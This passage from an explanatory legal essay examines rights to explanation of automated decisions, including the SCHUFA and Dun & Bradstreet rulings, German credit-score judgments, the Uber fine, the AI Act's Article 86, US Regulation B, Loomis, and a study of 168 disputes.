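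Neither article mentions an explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals are not binding. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not, because the binding articles required only a general account of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles countered that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her rights, including the right to contest a decision. Under Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's reading, the lender could send every applicant the same page about how it calculates scores, while under Selbst and Powles's it would probably have to tell the refused applicant about the missed payment.

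### Is a credit score a decision?

These rights depend on an automated decision, and lenders often buy their scores from another company. In Germany the dominant seller is the credit bureau SCHUFA. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how banks referred rejected customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

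In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score. Had it ruled otherwise, nobody would have had to explain the score, because the bureau would have had no duty to and the bank often doesn't know how it was calculated. Under the ruling, Article 22 of the GDPR also prohibits businesses from giving scores "a determining role" in credit decisions unless an exception applies, as Bloomberg Law's *EU Court Delivers Blow to Consumer Credit Rating Firm Schufa* (2023) put it. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the Court left national courts to decide case by case whether a score determined a bank's decision.

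In OLG Nürnberg (2025), a credit bureau had told three banks that a man was a very critical risk, with a 1.93% or 3.92% probability of meeting his obligations. The court took the view that he had to prove the scores had determined the banks' decisions to refuse him, and that the bureau did not have to help him by supplying details.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The fullest ruling on explanation is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

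The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to tell CK about the logic involved. The bureau challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told her. The court ruled against the bureau in October 2019, finding that its statement that certain socio-demographic data were "given equal weighting" did not let CK understand how it had arrived at her score. The judgment became final, but the city authorities in Vienna refused CK's request to enforce it. They thought the bureau had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the judgment.

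CK sued again, and the Vienna court noticed a contradiction, which was a more serious problem than vagueness. The information the bureau had given her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the phone company's refusal had rated her unfit to pay €10 a month. Even a perfectly clear account of the score she was given would not have explained why she was refused the contract.

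The court appointed an expert, who listed what the bureau had to disclose. The table compares that list with what the lender in the loan example would have to provide.

| The expert's minimum for the credit bureau | The equivalent for the lender |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | An income of 36 and one missed payment |
| The mathematical formula | 40 + 0.5 × income − 20 × missed payments |
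| The value assigned to CK for each factor | +18 for income and −20 for the missed payment |
| The ranges within which different data count the same | Any income bands, if everyone earning 30 to 40 got the same points |
| Scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Other applicants' results over a year |

The ranges in the fourth row show how the system turns raw facts into the values it uses, a step that NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* calls feature engineering. Such a disclosure could have helped victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which a program turned people's true annual incomes into false fortnightly ones. The last row would let CK check the explanation itself, because if the bureau had given someone with her details a different score, it could not have used the formula it described.

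The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision-making system worked and of its result in their case. Even if the system is complex, the company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because the person couldn't easily understand either.

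The Court of Justice did not impose the expert's list. It suggested that the Vienna court might find it enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues recommended in 2017.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. CK's bureau must account for the profile that led to the refusal, including why that profile differed from the one she had received. A company might struggle to meet this standard if it explained a complicated model with a simpler one that agreed with it nine times out of ten. The Court did not discuss such methods, though, and an accurate counterfactual would probably meet the standard.

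The Court also held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision effectively. A counterfactual may not achieve this because, as Freiesleben and colleagues showed, learning that a slightly different application would have succeeded does not prove that the refusal was wrong. A company might therefore follow the Court's suggestion about what to include in an explanation but do little to help people contest the decision.

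For wrong inputs, the Court pointed to the separate right in the opening words of Article 15(1), which gives people access to the data a company holds about them so that they can check whether the data are correct. Someone whose file contains a stranger's debt can therefore ask for the record as well as the explanation, and the record is more likely to expose the error.

A company can't withhold an explanation just by calling it a trade secret. If it believes the information would reveal a secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the claimant may see. The Court held that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A judge may therefore be able to check an explanation against the real system even if the claimant never sees the formula.

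CK won a final judgment in October 2019. More than five years later, the Court of Justice sent the case back to Vienna, where a judge still had to decide what information the bureau must give her.

### Four German judgments

German courts had long let credit bureaus keep their methods secret, a practice that Blasek (2025) traces to a 2014 ruling protecting the formula, the weights and the comparison groups. After the European rulings, some German courts ordered bureaus to disclose much more.

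In April 2025, a regional court in Bavaria ordered a credit bureau to state what a woman's score would have been without each item of data (LG Bayreuth, 2025). If removing several similar items one at a time made no difference, the bureau had to state the score without all of them. Otherwise, items that affected the score could appear to have no effect. If a score depends only on whether someone has missed any payments, for example, removing one of two missed payments changes nothing.

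The order is less precise than it looks, because the bureau still has to choose a value to replace the item it leaves out. As with SHAP, the refused loan applicant's income would seem to have helped her if the bureau replaced it with zero, and to have hurt her if it used the average.

The Wiesbaden administrative court, which had sent the SCHUFA case to the Court of Justice, also found SCHUFA's explanations inadequate. SCHUFA had not told a consumer which factors and weights produced a score of 85.96%, and a lender had then refused the consumer a loan. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the decision requires the data protection authority to enforce fuller disclosure.

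Four other people won a similar case in Dresden in October 2025. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each of them a letter with a list of their stored data and a table of the scores it had reported to companies over the previous year. The table included a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history, but SCHUFA did not explain in the letters how it combined the ratings into a score.

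On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set these judgments aside to the extent that SCHUFA had lost, and sent the cases back to Dresden to be heard again. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the written reasons, which are better for consumers than the result. If a company based its decision mainly on a score, SCHUFA must tell the customer what rating it gave each kind of data and how much each rating counted. It can't refuse by claiming secrecy in general terms. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) also reports that the 2023 letters would not be enough.

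But people have a right to this explanation only if someone relied on the score in a decision with serious consequences. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court also ties the right to an Article 22 decision, in a ruling published by gesetzefinden.at (2026). The German judges doubted whether the right covers the "base score" that SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

The judges made it much easier to prove that a score led to a refusal. If SCHUFA sends a score to a lender on Monday and the lender refuses the applicant on Tuesday, a court will presume that the score was decisive. Hubrig calls this presumption the lightning-and-thunder rule and welcomes it. Rijo reports that the judges named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers.

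She objects that people can examine the system only after it has hurt them. The Harvard working group would probably have accepted this restriction, since it thought a decision should affect somebody before society demands reasons for it. The restriction does less harm when the data are wrong, because people can check their files even if no one has refused them. It is harder to defend when someone about to apply for a mortgage wants to know whether an old missed payment will matter.

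None of the four claimants has yet obtained the explanation. They have to redraft two requests that the judges found too vague, and the Dresden court has to decide how much detail SCHUFA owes them. SCHUFA has since replaced the disputed score. In 2025, Blasek put the number of criteria in the old score at more than 250. The new score has twelve, which SCHUFA discloses. This change may help consumers more than a careful explanation of the old score would have, and it is closer to what Rudin recommends. The lawsuits may not have caused it.

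Germany also has a new statutory rule on scoring, in force since 20 November 2026. An earlier government draft, which lapsed, would have required bureaus to disclose the data they used and the weight of the criteria that influenced a score most.

### A fine that explained nothing to the drivers

The largest penalty in this area is the Dutch data protection authority's €824,990,000 fine against Uber, reported on 8 October 2026 in the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine did not depend on explaining any particular decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system automatically suspended the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it closed their accounts permanently. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out.

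The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about its use of such decisions. It did not need to know why the system had suspended one driver and not another. This supports the view that regulators can hold companies to account without explanations, at least when the law forbids the practice itself.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The fine equals about €4.8 million per driver, but fines of this kind go to the state, and drivers who want compensation have to claim it separately. A driver who lost his account in 2019 may still not know which ratings counted against him, or whether they were really his. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

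### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can also ask an organisation to explain a decision it made using the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must significantly affect them, and they must think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

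The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act fills a gap in the GDPR because it also covers decisions in which a person took part. If a loan officer confirmed a refusal after a quick look at the score, the lender could argue that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply, but it would still owe an explanation under Article 86. The applicant would request the explanation from the lender, not the credit bureau. A lender whose staff had written the scoring formula themselves might not owe one, since the Act does not treat purely hand-written rules as AI.

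The date from which people can use the right in Article 86 is uncertain. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The European Commission's proposal for the postponement covered only the first three sections of Chapter III. That scope would leave Article 86 with its original date of 2 August 2026.

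But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the sections that the proposal postponed. A lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that legislators who wanted to delay her right would have said so. The lender's argument seems slightly stronger, so an applicant who is refused credit before December 2027 would be wise to rely on the GDPR as well.

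The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate bill in November 2025. The bill would reword Article 22 so that a company could count an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It would also let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data.

German companies already complain about such requests. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026) describes a customer who had lost his records and asked his insurer for more than ten years of premium changes. The Federal Court of Justice did not accept that all of this information was personal data. Under the bill, a lender might accuse an applicant it had refused of using data protection law to get a loan. Her best answer would be that the Court of Justice sees the explanation's main purpose as letting her contest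 the decision.

### The reasons an American lender must give

In the United States, an applicant who is refused credit can get the lender's reasons without showing that a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones the lender acted on, so it can't just write that she failed to reach the required score.

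The official commentary on the regulation suggests two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose which reasons to report. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

These methods can produce different letters. As before, suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 and 0.2 missed payments. Suppose also that applicants who only just pass average an income of 26 and 0.1 missed payments, which gives them an average score of 51.

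| Factor | Her points | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +18 | 7 below | 5 above |
| Missed payments | −20 | 16 below | 18 below |

Both methods give the missed payment as the first reason, but only the comparison with all applicants would add her income as a second, which might lead her to look for a better-paid job. The commentary permits either method. SHAP's users face the same choice when they pick a reference group.

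The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Missed payments" could therefore be enough. She would have to use her separate right to see her credit report to discover that the debt came from a furniture shop she had never used.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complicated model does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on guidance, because it is in Regulation B itself. That November the Bureau proposed a more substantial change, which was to stop recognising disparate impact under Regulation B. This would affect people who want to prove discrimination with statistics, but not what a refusal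 letter must contain.

Colorado went further in a 2024 AI law that, as passed, required companies to give people the principal reasons for adverse decisions, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. This would have combined an explanation with some of the remedies that critics of explanation want. The law's start date moved from February 2026 to June 2026 and then to January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether such duties help people get decisions changed.

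### Sentencing with a secret formula

Criminal defendants in America have had less success getting an explanation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had considered his COMPAS risk scores before sentencing him to six years in prison. COMPAS's developer kept the formula secret, so Loomis could not find out how it weighed the facts about him. He argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

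The state's Supreme Court rejected the argument. It reasoned that Loomis could read the questionnaire and check whether the answers were true. It also said that a judge could consider the score alongside other information but could not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. In future, officials would have to warn judges in writing about the score's limits, including that the company did not disclose how it weighted the factors.

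Checking the answers may not be enough. Glenn Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his own COMPAS questionnaire but could not tell how much it mattered. The Wisconsin court left Loomis with the same problem, since he could look for false inputs but could not measure their effect. Judges receive a written warning that information is missing, but not the information itself. A European court facing the same claim of secrecy could at least ask to see the formula in private.

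### What happened in 168 cases

Stewart collected 168 disputes from 19 countries, dating from 2012 to 2025, because a few well-known ones may not be typical. Stewart mainly compares claimants who had access to evidence about the system, such as its inputs, results or logic, with those who did not.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
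| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Of the 109 claimants with some access, 101 succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without. The six who failed despite full access had all brought claims against online platforms. They had examined the recommendation algorithms in detail, but Stewart reports that they lost because an American law, Section 230, shields platforms from such claims.

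Even if every unresolved claimant without access won and every one with access lost, claimants with access would still have the higher success rate, 72% against 64%. This doesn't show that access to evidence causes success. Stewart thinks the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach this stage. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. Claimants who get access and find nothing wrong may give up before a court rules. A judge may also be more willing to order disclosure in a case that already looks strong.

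The claimants were also quite unlike the refused loan applicant. In 85 of the 120 resolved cases, a government agency or a well-funded public interest organisation brought the claim, and all of these claimants had access to evidence. A regulator that can demand records will usually have evidence before it brings a claim.

Stewart classified every case alone and, on reclassifying 50 of them two weeks later, reached the same answer about access in 47 and about the quality of the explanation in 44. That is reasonably consistent, but it doesn't show whether another researcher would agree. The paper gives *Loomis* as an example of a claimant without access, though he had his answers and his scores. The totals also vary. A second table has 108 resolved cases with access and 13 without, and the text names four losing claimants with access outside the platform cases, while the main table allows for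 only two. These differences are too small to change the overall pattern, but the group without access has only 11 cases, so each classification noticeably affects its results.

Success is also broad here, covering judgments, court orders, settlements of at least $50,000 and formal findings by regulators. The Uber fine would therefore count as a success for the drivers, and so would CK's 2019 judgment, although it did not get her an explanation. The only success without access came in 2021, when California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after public and political pressure.

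One of the clearer successes for claimants required very little explanation of how the software made decisions. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the American employment regulator's claim that it automatically rejected older applicants. According to the regulator's complaint, the company rejected a woman, then offered her an interview when she reapplied with a more recent date of birth and an otherwise identical application. Her second application served as a what-if test, and the result suggested that she had been rejected because of her age, a reason that an official explanation might have left out.

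All four claimants who had detailed explanations but no access to evidence lost, which suggests that explanations are not enough to win a lawsuit, although four cases are very few. Court records are much less informative about what explanations do before anyone sues. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of a missed payment, and she proves the next day that the debt isn't hers and gets the loan, there will be no court case. There will also be no case if the explanation sounds so reasonable that she accepts a refusal she could have overturned.
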